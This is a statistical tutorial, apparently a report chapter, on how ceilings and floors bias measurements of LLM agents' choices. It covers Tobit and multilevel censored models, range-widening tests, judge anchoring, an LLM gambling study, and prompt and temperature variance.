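A hypothetical steady agent has a latent mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Half of its runs are at the limit and most of the others are only a few points below, so its average is 96.0. An erratic agent has a latent mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 60. About 3% of its latent values are below zero, and the software raises them to the lower limit of 0. This adds σφ(μ/σ) − μ(1 − Φ(μ/σ)), or 0.8 points, to the 80.7 that the formula gives, for an average of about 81.5. The erratic agent therefore appears 14.5 points more cautious than the steady one, even though its latent mean is 10 points higher.

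This happens because the limit cuts off only the high side of the spread. We record 100 when the erratic agent would have spent 170, but still record 50 when it would have spent 50. The low values pull the average down, with no values above 100 to offset them.

Counting the runs at the limit happens to rank the agents correctly in this example, with 50% for the steady agent and 57% for the erratic one, but it can rank other agents wrongly. An agent with a latent mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 10 reaches the limit in 84% of its runs, while one with a higher latent mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 60 reaches it in only 69%.

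Large differences in spread are common among LLM agents. In the public goods game described earlier, o3-mini's contributions varied far more at the high reasoning setting than at the medium one. Any setting that makes choices more variable can appear to make the agent more cautious. For a latent mean of 100, increasing the standard deviation from 10 to 30 lowers the average choice from 96.0 to 88.0. If raising the temperature caused that increase, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that a higher temperature makes the agent more cautious.

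### Flattened slopes

Evaluators also vary something by degrees and fit a line. Suppose the prompt mentions how much money the agent will receive next month, with a different figure in each run, and each extra $1,000 raises the latent share by 2 points. The line that ordinary least squares fits to the recorded choices will be flatter than that. (Least squares is the standard method of fitting a line. It makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points as small as possible.)

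Greene (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Bias of the Ordinary Least Squares Estimator*, worked out by how much. *Censoring and Selection*, a textbook chapter, gives the result in its simplest form, which holds when the quantity the evaluator varies is itself normally distributed:

fitted slope = latent slope × (1 − share of runs at the limit)

A small increase in next month's money changes the recorded choice by the full amount when the run is below the limit and not at all when it is at the limit. If 37% of runs are at the limit, a latent slope of 2 therefore becomes a fitted slope of 1.26.

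The formula is exact only under that condition, but Greene found that the results for his special cases were also fairly robust approximations elsewhere. The instruction that added 20 points is a good test of this, because an instruction is either present or absent and so is far from normally distributed. With the two versions of the prompt pooled, 50% of the first agent's runs are below the limit, so the formula predicts a rise of 10 points, and the average rose by exactly 10. For the second agent, 10.3% are below the limit, which predicts a rise of 2.1 points, and the actual rise was 1.9.

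Dropping the runs at the limit doesn't correct the slope. The lecture slides *Censoring and Truncation* describe the problem as an omitted variable. The average of the remaining runs depends on both the quantity of interest and how much of the distribution the limit cuts off, but a straight line accounts only for the first. Runs with a lot of money coming next month stay in the data only if the agent happened to be unusually restrained. If next month's money accounts for a fifth of the variance in the latent values, the fitted slope falls from 2 to about 1.0, which is lower than the 1.26 obtained by keeping every run.

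### Understated variance and weakened correlations

The limit reduces the spread of recorded choices, as the last column of the table of latent means shows. All four agents have a latent standard deviation of 30, but the standard deviations of their recorded choices range from 20.8 for the most cautious agent to 3.6 for the boldest. The boldest agent therefore looks about six times as consistent as the most cautious. This can mislead anyone looking for dispositions, because consistency across runs is part of what one would expect of a disposition, and here it is produced by the limit.

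Underestimating the variance also distorts measures that depend on it. Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For the agents with latent means of 90 and 130, it should be 40/30, or 1.33, but the recorded choices give 0.96. This is proportionally a smaller loss than in the raw difference, which fell from 40 to 15.1, because the standard deviation shrank too. The two errors may not offset each other to the same degree in other comparisons.

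Correlations weaken for a related reason. Suppose a questionnaire score and an agent's latent values are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.50. The score's correlation with the recorded choices falls to 0.45 when 37% of the runs are at the limit, and to 0.30 when 84% are. A moderate share of runs at the limit therefore reduces a correlation much less than it reduces a slope.

The damage is greater when one tries to rank the agents nearest the limit. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows this with simulated examinees. As the researchers made the population more able without changing the test, the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, and a rank correlation measuring how well the estimates ordered the top fifth of examinees fell from 0.545 to 0.276. The researchers had hoped that a scale with built-in bounds would do better, but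 it gave almost identical results. They explain that the information is missing from the data, so no change of scale can restore it.

LLMs' ratings of their own confidence show a similar pattern outside a simulation. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 37.3% of these ratings were the maximum, 10 out of 10, compared with 6.0% at the corresponding end of the scale for effort. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on tasks where the ratings varied more. The correlation across tasks was 0.32, so the spread of the ratings explains only a small part of the difference between tasks. Some tasks may also have had little spread because the model had good reason to be sure of every answer.

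### A ceiling test for AI judges

Developers often use one LLM to grade the output of another. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether an earlier score sways such a judge. Eight LLMs graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the grading rules. In another, it also saw a note saying that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a random "prior score" between 0 and 3.99. The note lowered the average scores of seven of the eight judges by 0.03 to 0.71 points.

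A ceiling could produce a drop like this without anchoring. Suppose a judge's latent score for a text averages 5, and the extra note leaves that average unchanged but makes the judge more erratic, raising the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.6. By the capped-mean formula, the average recorded score falls from 4.92 to 4.76. For a text with a latent mean of 4, the same change in spread lowers the average by only 0.01. If this were the whole explanation, the drop should be large for texts that score near 5 and close to zero for the rest.

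To test that prediction, the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 160 pairs of judge and text. They regressed the change in score on the distance to the ceiling, defined as 5 minus the pair's average without the note. The coefficient was 0.211, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.408, so drops did tend to be larger near the ceiling. After adjustment for the judge and the type of task, the estimate was 0.297, but the interval went from −0.054 to 0.647. A second regression used only the size of the change, not its direction, and its adjusted coefficient was close to zero, at −0.016.

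They also looked separately at the 60 pairs whose average without the note was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of the 60, by 0.227 points on average (interval 0.098 to 0.343). This result is more convincing because a limit half a point or more away shouldn't lower scores that much unless the judges became extremely erratic.

The paper concludes that closeness to the ceiling is not a sufficient explanation, and the evidence supports little more than that. The interval in the adjusted regression is wide, so a ceiling may have enlarged some of the drops. It may also have hidden part of others, because a judge whose latent score fell from 5.6 to 5.1 would have recorded a 5 both times.

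The regression can also produce a positive coefficient when there is no ceiling effect, because the score without the note appears on both sides, in the distance and in the change. If that score is high by luck, the distance is too small and the drop too large. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) distinguishes the same two effects in students who sit two exams. A ceiling compresses the high scores, while regression to the mean brings a lucky first result back down on the second exam. Luck was a small risk for Kapetanovic and colleagues, who made 400 calls per condition for each pair, but it would be a larger one for an evaluator with five runs per agent.

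### Floor and ceiling diagnostics for self-reports

A near-zero correlation raises the opposite concern, that a limit has hidden a real relationship. This concern arose in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared what 11 LLMs reported about themselves with what they did in four tasks. The tasks included a card game about risk and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to give way to another person's opinion. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, questions about the specific behaviour predicted it fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.40 over three of the tasks. A standard inventory of five broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the same tasks.

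To see whether limits were responsible, the researchers calculated several figures for each measure:

- the share of the possible range that the scores covered;
- the share of scores within 0.5% of the lowest or highest value;
- the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, which here shows how consistently one can rank the models across conditions.

In the shared conversations, no personality scores were at either limit, and the ICCs were between 0.83 and 0.96. On some of the more specific questions, up to 23.7% of the scores were at the maximum. The more specific questions still predicted behaviour better than the personality inventory, so clustering of questionnaire scores at the limits can't explain why the inventory failed.

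After a questionnaire about judging independently, 99.7% of the sycophancy scores were at the minimum and the ICC was about zero. The researchers attribute this to priming, since the models could still see their own answers in favour of independence. After a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, the scores covered the whole range. The summary table pools the two versions and shows sycophancy covering 100% of its range with an ICC of 1.00, so a reader of the table alone would miss the clustering at the minimum. It's better to run such diagnostics separately for each condition, for the same reason that it's better to count choices at the limit separately.

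Scores also piled up when the researchers gave the models personas and asked about personality in a separate conversation. Openness, one of the five traits, was at its maximum in 48.2% of cases. Under the normal model, a pile-up of that size lowers a correlation by only about 14%, which is too little to erase a solid relationship.

However, the diagnostics don't measure how much each model's answers vary between conditions, and the study's within-model correlations depend on that variation. The ICC measures differences between models, and a model that gives nearly the same middling answers in every condition passes the floor and ceiling checks. Such a model may be easy to rank, but its answers vary too little to reveal a correlation. GPT-4o mini came close to this in the personality inventory, where its answers to individual questions hardly varied across the conditions without personas.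 Evaluators should therefore report the standard deviation within each agent alongside the share of its choices at each limit.

### When a plain average is the right answer

If hardly any choices are at a limit, the correction is too small to matter. For example, an agent with a latent mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 reaches the upper limit of 100 in 2.3% of its runs, and its average choice is 59.8.

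In other cases a large pile-up is harmless because the limit hides no more extreme values. When each record is a single yes-or-no decision scored as 0 or 100, every value is at a limit and the average is the percentage of yeses. This may explain another result in Kocielnik and colleagues' diagnostics, where 45.8% of the sycophancy scores from separate conversations were at the minimum and the other 54.2% were at the maximum. A choice of 100 that is a corner solution is also an accurate record of what the agent chose.

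Even with censored choices, the plain average is correct for some purposes, such as forecasting total spending. Suppose a company gives the budget agent 1,000 budgets of $100 each, with the same limit and task as in the test. It should expect to spend about $82,400. A forecast based on the latent mean of 90 would be $7,600 too high, because that mean includes amounts above the $100 the agent can spend.

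## Deciding what the estimate should describe

The plain average suits a spending forecast, but someone planning to give the budget agent more money may need its latent mean instead. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to estimate before choosing a statistical method. There are three main candidates:

- The *latent value*, what the agent would have chosen without the limit, matters for predicting behaviour with a larger budget, and for comparing the dispositions of agents that often reach the limit.
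- The *expected choice* is the average amount the agent will choose within the actual range. It matters for anything that depends on the money spent under the present cap.
- The *probability of choosing the limit* matters when reaching the limit is itself the event to worry about. An agent that spends its whole budget has nothing left for an emergency.

The candidates can give very different accounts of the same change. Take the instruction from the earlier example, which adds 20 points to the budget agent's latent mean and leaves its standard deviation at 30:

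| Target | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent mean | 90 | 110 | 20 points |
| Expected choice | 82.4 | 92.4 | 10 points |
| Probability of choosing 100 | 37% | 63% | 26 percentage points |

Two evaluators could report effects of 20 and 10 and both be right if they are estimating different quantities, so evaluators should state which one they mean.

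Even with a larger budget, the latent mean differs slightly from the forecast average. If the agent could spend up to 150, the capped-mean formula gives an average of 89.7, because about 2% of runs would reach the new limit. This forecast also depends on the shape of the curve above 100, where there are no interior choices to check it against. *Identification* is the question of whether even unlimited data could determine the quantity sought. *Testing identifying assumptions in Tobit Models* (2024) lists normality of the latent variables among the assumptions that identification depends on in these models.

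### The dispute over latent values

Econometricians disagree about whether the latent value is worth estimating when the limit is a real choice. In *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, Angrist and Pischke argue against it using the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned nearly 6,000 people to different insurance plans. People with free care averaged $749 a year in medical expenses, while people who had to pay roughly the first $150 of their outpatient costs averaged $608. About 20% of the whole sample spent nothing. Because the assignment was random, the $141 difference estimates the effect of free care on average spending, regardless of how many people spent nothing.

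A Tobit model would instead estimate the plan's effect on a latent expenditure that can be negative. Angrist and Pischke call this "a puzzling construct", because some people really do spend nothing on health care and nobody will ever observe the negative amounts. They also object that converting the latent effect back into dollars requires assumptions about the latent variable's distribution, such as normality and equal spread, which the difference in averages doesn't require.

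They do accept latent-variable models for truly censored data, meaning that the latent value has a real counterpart and the researcher cares about that counterpart. Their example is a US government survey that caps very high earnings to protect privacy, where the uncapped figure exists on a tax return. They think such cases are rare.

Angrist (2001), in *Estimation of Limited Dependent Variable Models With Dummy Endogenous Regressors*, had already made a similar argument about working hours. He accepted that a theory of how people choose their hours could give the latent variable a meaning, such as the gap between the wage offered and the value a person puts on an hour of free time. But he argued that even then, the latent coefficients alone would not predict anything observable.

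Wooldridge (2017), in *Two-Part Models and Selection Models for Corner Solution Outcomes*, agrees that the zeros are real ("A zero is a zero!") but still uses the Tobit model. His example has 4,268 potential donors to charity, of whom 2,561 gave nothing. In the fitted model, one more mailing a year raises the latent gift by 1.54 Dutch guilders. He multiplies this latent effect by each person's probability of giving something, which gives an average effect of 0.60 guilders on the actual gift. The adjustment is needed for the same reason that a rise in the budget agent's latent mean affects only the runs below the limit. Wooldridge uses the latent variable to get a curve that never predicts a negative gift, and he interprets the curve rather than the variable.

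Both sides want effects on the observed outcome, but they disagree about whether the Tobit model is useful for estimating them. The choice of model often makes little difference. Angrist and Pischke estimate that having more than two children reduced mothers' working hours by 5.92 with an ordinary regression, and by 5.87 or 6.56 with a Tobit model, depending on which mothers they average over. In Wooldridge's data, however, the ordinary regression estimates the effect of an extra mailing at 0.34 guilders, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 1.12, while the interval for the Tobit effect runs from 0.08 to 1.11. The two estimates are compatible, but only the Tobit analysis, which relies on more assumptions, would persuade a charity that mailings work.

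In *Comment*, a published reply to Angrist, Imbens argues that deciding what to estimate is separate from deciding which model to fit. He agrees with Angrist on the first decision but still prefers models that account for the limits, because a straight line can give implausible predictions at extreme values. For example, a line fitted to the budget agent's choices might predict that it will spend 108% of its budget.

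The average of the interior choices is a poor fourth target for estimating the instruction's effect, although Wooldridge reports the corresponding figure for people who gave something. Angrist and Pischke warn against treating a change in such an average as a causal effect, even in a randomised experiment, because the treatment changes who is in the group. When the instruction adds 20 points to every latent value, each run that stays below the limit rises by 20. But the average of the budget agent's interior choices rises only from about 72 to 79, because the highest of the original interior runs move to the limit and drop out of the average.

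### Does an AI agent have a latent value?

If software clips an agent's proposals, as it did for Wong and Campajola's simulated broker, the latent value corresponds to the proposal before clipping, which someone could record. This is true censoring by Angrist and Pischke's standard if the evaluator cares about the proposals themselves.

When the prompt states the maximum and an LLM answers "100", however, nobody has discarded a larger number, because the model never produced one. To say it "would have spent 130" is to make a claim about its answer to a different prompt, and the objection to latent spending seems as strong here as it was for health care.

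An evaluator can run the same prompt on an LLM hundreds of times, changing only the maximum, and the model will have no memory of earlier runs. This isn't possible with a household. The evaluator can therefore test the claim about 130, and Angrist and Pischke's point that there will never be data on the latent value is too pessimistic for an agent whose upper limit is an arbitrary number in a prompt. Their point still holds for many lower limits, since no agent can spend less than nothing. An evaluator could let players in a public goods game take tokens from the pool as well as contribute them, but a player who contributed nothing would then also be declining to take, which is a different decision from declining to give.

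Wooldridge's approach works for agents under the present cap, whatever the choices of 100 mean, but it doesn't justify forecasts for a higher cap. Two models can fit the choices up to 100 equally well and give completely different predictions for a cap of 150, so a good fit within the current range is little evidence that a forecast beyond it is right.

### The range-widening test

The simplest way to find out is to raise the limit and see what happens to the choices that were at it. For the budget agent, the evaluator could do 100 runs with a limit of 100 and 100 more with a limit of 150 in the same units, starting a fresh conversation for each run.

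A bigger budget gives the agent more money as well as a higher spending limit. To change only the limit, the evaluator can put $150 in the agent's account in both conditions and cap spending at $100 in one and $150 in the other. The evaluator also needs to compare the $100-cap condition with the original task, in case the extra money alone changes the agent's choices.

Suppose the 63 interior choices don't change. The table shows three things that could happen to the other 37:

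| The 37 choices at 100 | Choices at exactly 100 | Choices at 150 | Average of all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the limit and spread out above 100 | about 0 | about 2 | 89.7 |
| Stay at 100 | 37 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Jump to the new limit | 0 | 37 | 100.9 |

If the choices rise when the limit is raised, the old cap was holding back a range of larger amounts, and a latent value usefully describes the agent. Their spread also tests the normal curve, which predicts that about 35 of them will fall between 100 and 150. If they all land at 105, the old cap did restrict the agent's choices, but the curve greatly overestimated how far above 100 they would go.

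If the choices at 100 stay there after the limit is raised, the old limit wasn't constraining them. Perhaps everything worth buying costs 100, or the agent prefers round numbers, or a user told it to spend that amount. In that case, the latent mean of 90 was an artifact of the statistical model, and the plain average was the right estimate.

If the choices jump to the new limit of 150, the agent may have a rule of taking the maximum, the payoffs may make the maximum its best choice, or its latent value may be well above 150. Raising the limit again helps to separate these explanations, because an agent with a finite latent value should eventually choose less than the limit. If its choices stay at the limit however far it is raised, the probability of choosing the limit describes the agent better than any amount does, and a model that treats the limit as a separate choice would suit the data.

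The evaluator should count the choices at each limit, because averages can't reliably separate these outcomes. If about half of the 37 choices stay at 100 and the rest jump to 150, the average is about 91.6, which is hard to distinguish from the 89.7 expected if they all follow the limit. A rise of more than 18.5 points in the average does show that the interior choices went up, because only 37% of the choices were at the old limit and each of those can rise by at most 50.

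### Choosing a bet and having a wider range

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, ran an experiment in which the range of bets and the freedom to choose among them changed together, and then tried to separate the two. Six LLMs played a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. The game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. Under fixed betting, the model could bet $10 or stop. Under variable betting, it could bet any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100 that its balance covered. Each model played 1,600 games under each rule, spread over 32 prompts.

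| Model | Bankrupt, fixed betting | Bankrupt, variable betting | Average bet, variable betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.8 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.8 |

Gemini's average bet does not show that some of its bets cluster at or near the limit. Of its 769 bankruptcies under variable betting, 320 came on the first bet, which is possible only if the model stakes all or nearly all of its starting $100. Since 70% of bets lose, Gemini probably opened about 460 of its 1,600 games with a bet that large.

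The comparison doesn't show why variable betting was so much worse, because variable betting let the models both choose their bets and bet ten times as much. To separate these two effects, the researchers ran games with the same maximum bet under both rules. Under one rule, the models had to bet the maximum every time or stop. Under the other, they could bet any amount up to it. Three models played 50 games in each condition. The bankruptcy rates below are averages over the three models, and the last three columns give each model's average bet when it was free to choose.

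| Maximum bet | Bankrupt, fixed | Bankrupt, free to choose | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% | $6.8 | $8.0 | $9.8 |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% | $15.6 | $16.3 | $27.2 |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% | $18.4 | $19.5 | $42.6 |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% | $20.8 | $26.2 | $47.9 |

Models that could choose went bankrupt more often at every maximum, even though they bet less per round. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the freedom to choose, which seems only partly right. Freedom added 7 percentage points to the bankruptcy rate when the maximum was $10 and 45 points when it was $70, so the width of the range mattered greatly once a model could choose. The prompts in these games also contained all five of the study's additions, including an instruction to set a target and a hint about hidden patterns. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never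 went bankrupt under either rule.

Another experiment, with LLaMA-3.1-8B, added one freedom at a time:

- When the researchers set every bet at $70, the model went bankrupt in 2% of games.
- When it chose one bet of up to $70 and had to keep it, the rate was 5%.
- When it could choose again each round, up to $70, the rate was 85%.
- When the maximum rose to $100, the rate was 80%.

The big increase came when the model could choose again after a loss. With a fixed bet, it usually quit after its first loss, but when it could change the bet, it played about 16 rounds.

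The last step is a small test that raised the maximum bet from $70 to $100. The average bet barely changed, from $30.9 to $31.1. But the higher maximum can only matter while the model has more than $70, and a model that keeps losing soon has less. Widening an already generous range made little difference to this model, but the test didn't measure the effect of raising the maximum from $10 to $70.

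### When the new range changes the behaviour

The range-widening test assumes that the latent value stays the same when the limit moves. That may be false, because an LLM can use the stated maximum as evidence of what amount is reasonable. Wang and colleagues found that a list of permitted amounts often changed the average choice, which makes this a realistic concern.

Comparing average bets at several limits gives a rough check on whether a limit only holds back larger bets. If so, each extra dollar of range raises the average by the share of bets the limit was still holding back, and that share can't grow as the limit rises. For Gemini, the average rose by 87 cents per extra dollar between $10 and $30, then by 77 cents and 27 cents over the next two steps, which fits simple censoring. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 42, 16 and 34 cents. The rise from 16 to 34 cents suggests that the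 higher limit may have encouraged larger bets, though with 50 games per condition it could be chance. The limit also affects how long games last and how much money the model has left, so bets at different limits don't come from identical situations.

A cleaner check is to raise a limit that no run has reached. In the condition where LLaMA chose a single bet, it never chose the $70 maximum. If an evaluator raised that maximum to $100 and the bets went up, the new range must have changed the behaviour, because the old limit couldn't have been restricting the bets.

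In the extreme case, an agent treats the range as a scale. If the budget agent's limit rose from 100 to 150, its interior choices might rise from an average of 72 to 108, and its choices at the limit from 100 to 150. The overall average would then rise by about 41 points, far more than the 18.5 that the choices at the old limit could add. Such an agent has no single amount that it would choose without a limit. It tends to spend about 82% of its limit, so the evaluator should estimate that proportion instead of a dollar amount.

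## Fitting a censored regression to repeated runs

If the evaluator wants the budget agent's latent mean and has good reason to treat the 37 choices of 100 as censored, a Tobit model can estimate that mean from all 100 runs. It uses *maximum likelihood*, in which software searches for the latent mean μ and standard deviation σ that make the recorded choices most probable.

### The three parts of the likelihood

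For any candidate values of μ and σ, each run contributes one number:

- A choice of 0 contributes Φ((0 − μ)/σ), the probability of a latent value at or below 0.
- An interior choice y contributes φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ, the density at y.
- A choice of 100 contributes 1 − Φ((100 − μ)/σ), the probability of a latent value at or above 100.

The likelihood is the product of these numbers over all the runs:

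L(μ, σ) = ∏(y = 0) Φ((0 − μ)/σ) × ∏(0 < y < 100) φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ × ∏(y = 100) [1 − Φ((100 − μ)/σ)]

Interior choices and choices at the limit have opposite effects on the estimate of the latent mean. With σ fixed at 30, raising the mean from 90 to 100 makes each choice of 100 more probable (0.50 instead of 0.37) but lowers the density at an interior choice of 72 from 0.0111 to 0.0086. Over the agent's whole record the second effect is larger, so a mean of 100 has only about 1/130 the likelihood of a mean of 90.

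If no choice lies at one of the limits, the term for that limit drops out of the likelihood. In UCLA's aptitude example, the lowest of the 200 scores was 352, so the lower limit, a score of 200, did not affect the fit.

To turn this into a regression, replace μ with a formula such as β₀ + β₁x, where x is 1 if the prompt contains a certain instruction and 0 if it doesn't. Then β₁ is the instruction's effect on the latent mean, and its effect on the recorded choice is smaller. (The formula need not be a straight line. It can also be the choice that a utility function implies, which is useful for recovering preferences.)

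Some programs print the logarithm of σ instead of σ. UCLA's output has a second "intercept" of 4.185, which is the logarithm of a standard deviation of 65.7 points. Anyone who mistook 4.185 for the standard deviation would greatly underestimate how much the students differ.

### Solving the running example by hand

With one agent and no predictors, we can get a good estimate from just the number of choices below the limit (63 of 100) and the average of those 63 (72).

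Start with the share below the limit. A table of the normal distribution shows that 63% of values lie below a point 0.332 standard deviations above the mean. The limit is therefore 0.332 standard deviations above the latent mean:

100 − μ = 0.332σ

Next, use the interior average. The derivation of the capped mean showed that the interior choices add μΦ(a) − σφ(a) to the overall average, where a is 0.332. Dividing by their share, Φ(a), gives their own average:

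72 = μ − σ × φ(a)/Φ(a) = μ − 0.599σ

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates μ and leaves 28 = 0.931σ. So σ is about 30, and μ is 100 − 0.332 × 30, or 90.

*Testing identifying assumptions in Tobit Models* uses the same reasoning to explain why the data can identify a Tobit model. The share of choices at the limit gives only the distance between the limit and the mean in standard deviations. The interior choices supply the second equation, which converts that distance into points. If every run were at the limit, the data would not identify the mean.

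If the model is right, the estimate of 90 has a standard error of about 3.3, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 83.5 to 96.5. The standard error would have been 3.0 if the evaluator had seen all 100 latent values, so censoring reduces precision only slightly, and most of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

Two equations with two unknowns have a solution for almost any record, so finding one is no evidence that the latent values are normal. But the hand solution doesn't use the spread of the interior choices, so that spread can serve as a check. With a latent mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, the interior choices should have a standard deviation of about 20. If it is 10 instead, the hand solution stays the same, but maximum likelihood, which uses the spread, gives a mean of about 88 and a standard deviation of about 23. With those values, 30% of the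 runs should be at the limit, but 37% are. The economist Forrest Nelson based a test on this kind of comparison in 1981.

### Several prompts and agents

The likelihood is a product over runs, which assumes that the runs are independent. This assumption is reasonable for fresh runs of one prompt if the evaluator only wants to know about that prompt. It fails when the evaluator wants to know how the agent behaves across prompts, because all runs of one prompt share the effects of its particular wording.

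A *multilevel* Tobit model handles this by adding a term for the prompt:

y* = μ + v + e

Here μ is the latent mean for one agent and condition. Every run of a prompt shares the same shift v, which has a standard deviation of τ across prompts. The term e varies from run to run with a standard deviation of σ. Both v and e are normally distributed, and the limits apply to y* as before. To fit the model, software multiplies the likelihood contributions of all runs of a prompt for each possible value of v, then averages over those values. If a prompt's wording can affect one agent more than another, the model also needs a separate shift for each combination of agent and prompt.

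Stata's *metobit* command fits such models and lets the limits differ between observations, so an evaluator can analyse budgets of $100 and $150 together. The *xttobit* command fits a simpler version and can test whether the grouping matters by comparing that model with a Tobit model that ignores the groups. In a demonstration with a ceiling of 30 in Stata France's *Stata Tips #19*, the multilevel Tobit removed the bias of an ordinary multilevel model. The demonstration used linear, normal data, so it shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

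Unlike prompts, agents should usually each get their own μ, because an evaluator who compares three particular agents wants to know about those three. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands LLMs recommend, likewise treats models as fixed factors rather than random variation, on the grounds that the differences between them are systematic.

### How much repeated runs can tell

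*Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives a formula for the uncertainty of a benchmark score when an LLM answers each of n questions k times. Applied to latent amounts, with P prompts and R runs of each, it becomes

variance of the estimated mean = τ²/P + σ²/(P × R)

More runs per prompt reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. Suppose the budget agent's latent values have a standard deviation of 18 between wordings and 24 between runs of one wording. The variances, 324 and 576, add to 900, so the total standard deviation is again 30. The table shows three ways to use 100 runs, ignoring the small loss of precision from censoring.

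| Design | Standard error of the mean across wordings |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 18.2 |
| 10 wordings, 10 runs each | 6.2 |
| 100 wordings, 1 run each | 3.0 |

Increasing the first design to 10,000 runs would lower its standard error only to 18.0. The evaluator also wouldn't know that the standard error was this large, because runs of a single wording contain no information about τ. Software that treated those runs as independent would report a standard error of 2.4.

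Whether 18 and 24 are realistic depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 100 answers from each of 12 LLMs to each of 10 creativity prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and variation within a model accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%. The prompts were different creative tasks, though, and rewordings of one task would probably differ less.

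*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured repeated runs on a coding benchmark and found intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that repetition can't remove, so at 0.95, rerunning every problem many times removes at most 5% of the variance of a single pass. The budget agent's correlation would be 324/900, or 0.36, so repeated runs are more useful for it, but running new wordings is still better than repeating old ones.

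The wordings also have to ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the reasoning level constant. By that standard, "spend what you need" and "spend freely" are two conditions, each with its own μ. An evaluator who included the difference between them in τ would mistake the effect of an instruction for noise.

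### Sampling temperature

In a study of people, σ reflects the many things about a person that the researcher can't observe. In repeated runs of an LLM with the same prompt, much of σ comes from the random choice of words, which the evaluator can make more or less random by changing the temperature. The LLM gives every candidate for the next word a score, and software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring words.

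The budget agent's σ therefore describes the agent at one temperature. If changing the temperature altered only σ, the average choice would shift but the latent mean would not. The latent mean might change too, because changing word probabilities may also change the average amount. Temperature made no real difference to the reserve prices in the auction experiments of Feng and colleagues, so evaluators need to measure its effect in their own task.

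*Hidden Measurement Error* treats temperature as a fixed condition for this reason, and recommends reporting how the result changes with temperature. Averaging over more runs doesn't remove the effect of temperature. In a Tobit model, each temperature should have its own μ and σ. If the evaluator can test only one temperature, it should be the one that users will have.

The estimate of σ can also include drift in the model. *The Dice Roll Method* warns that changes over time can look like noise in data from a single period. If the evaluator runs all the cautious prompts first and the provider updates the model halfway through, the estimated effect of the prompts will include the effect of the update. Running the conditions in random order prevents this, and logging the date and model version of each run lets the evaluator detect drift.

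### Round numbers

LLMs often answer in round numbers. In experiments by Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, an agent's stated confidence clustered heavily around 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The Tobit likelihood treats an interior answer of 70 as a latent value of exactly 70. If the budget agent always answers in tens, however, 70 may stand for anything from 65 to 75. Its contribution to the likelihood should then be the probability of that interval:

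Φ((75 − μ)/σ) − Φ((65 − μ)/σ)

Statisticians call this *interval regression*. Roodman's *Mixed-Process Models with cmp* groups it with the Tobit model because both combine a linear formula with a normal error. Stata's list of *Multilevel estimators* includes a multilevel version.

The change makes little difference for interior answers, because an interval 10 points wide is narrow compared with a standard deviation of 30. It has more effect at the limit. An agent that rounds to the nearest ten will answer 100 whenever its latent value is at least 95. Replacing 100 with 95 in the hand solution gives 95 − 0.931σ = 72, so σ is 24.7 and μ is 86.8. Accounting for rounding therefore lowers the estimated latent mean by more than three points.

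The recorded answers usually show which treatment is right. If some runs chose 96 or 98, the agent doesn't always round, and 100 should keep its usual meaning. If most answers are multiples of ten and a few are other multiples of five, it is safer to give the tens wider intervals. None of this works for an agent that answers 50 out of habit, because its 50 isn't a rounded version of a nearby amount.

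### Runs that stop early

Each run discussed so far has ended with a choice, but many agents work through a task in steps, and a run can end before the agent has finished. Survival analysts, who study how long patients live or machines last, have long treated such cases as censored, but only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the outcome. If it is related, they call the censoring *informative*.

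Raghu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether an agent's stated chances of success were accurate. They state two conditions for treating a stopped run as ordinary censoring:

- For a given task, the time of the stop must be independent of when the outcome would have been settled.
- Given everything the agent did before the stop, the stop itself must carry no further information about success.

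A fixed limit on the number of steps can meet these conditions, but a monitor that stops runs because they seem to be failing violates them.

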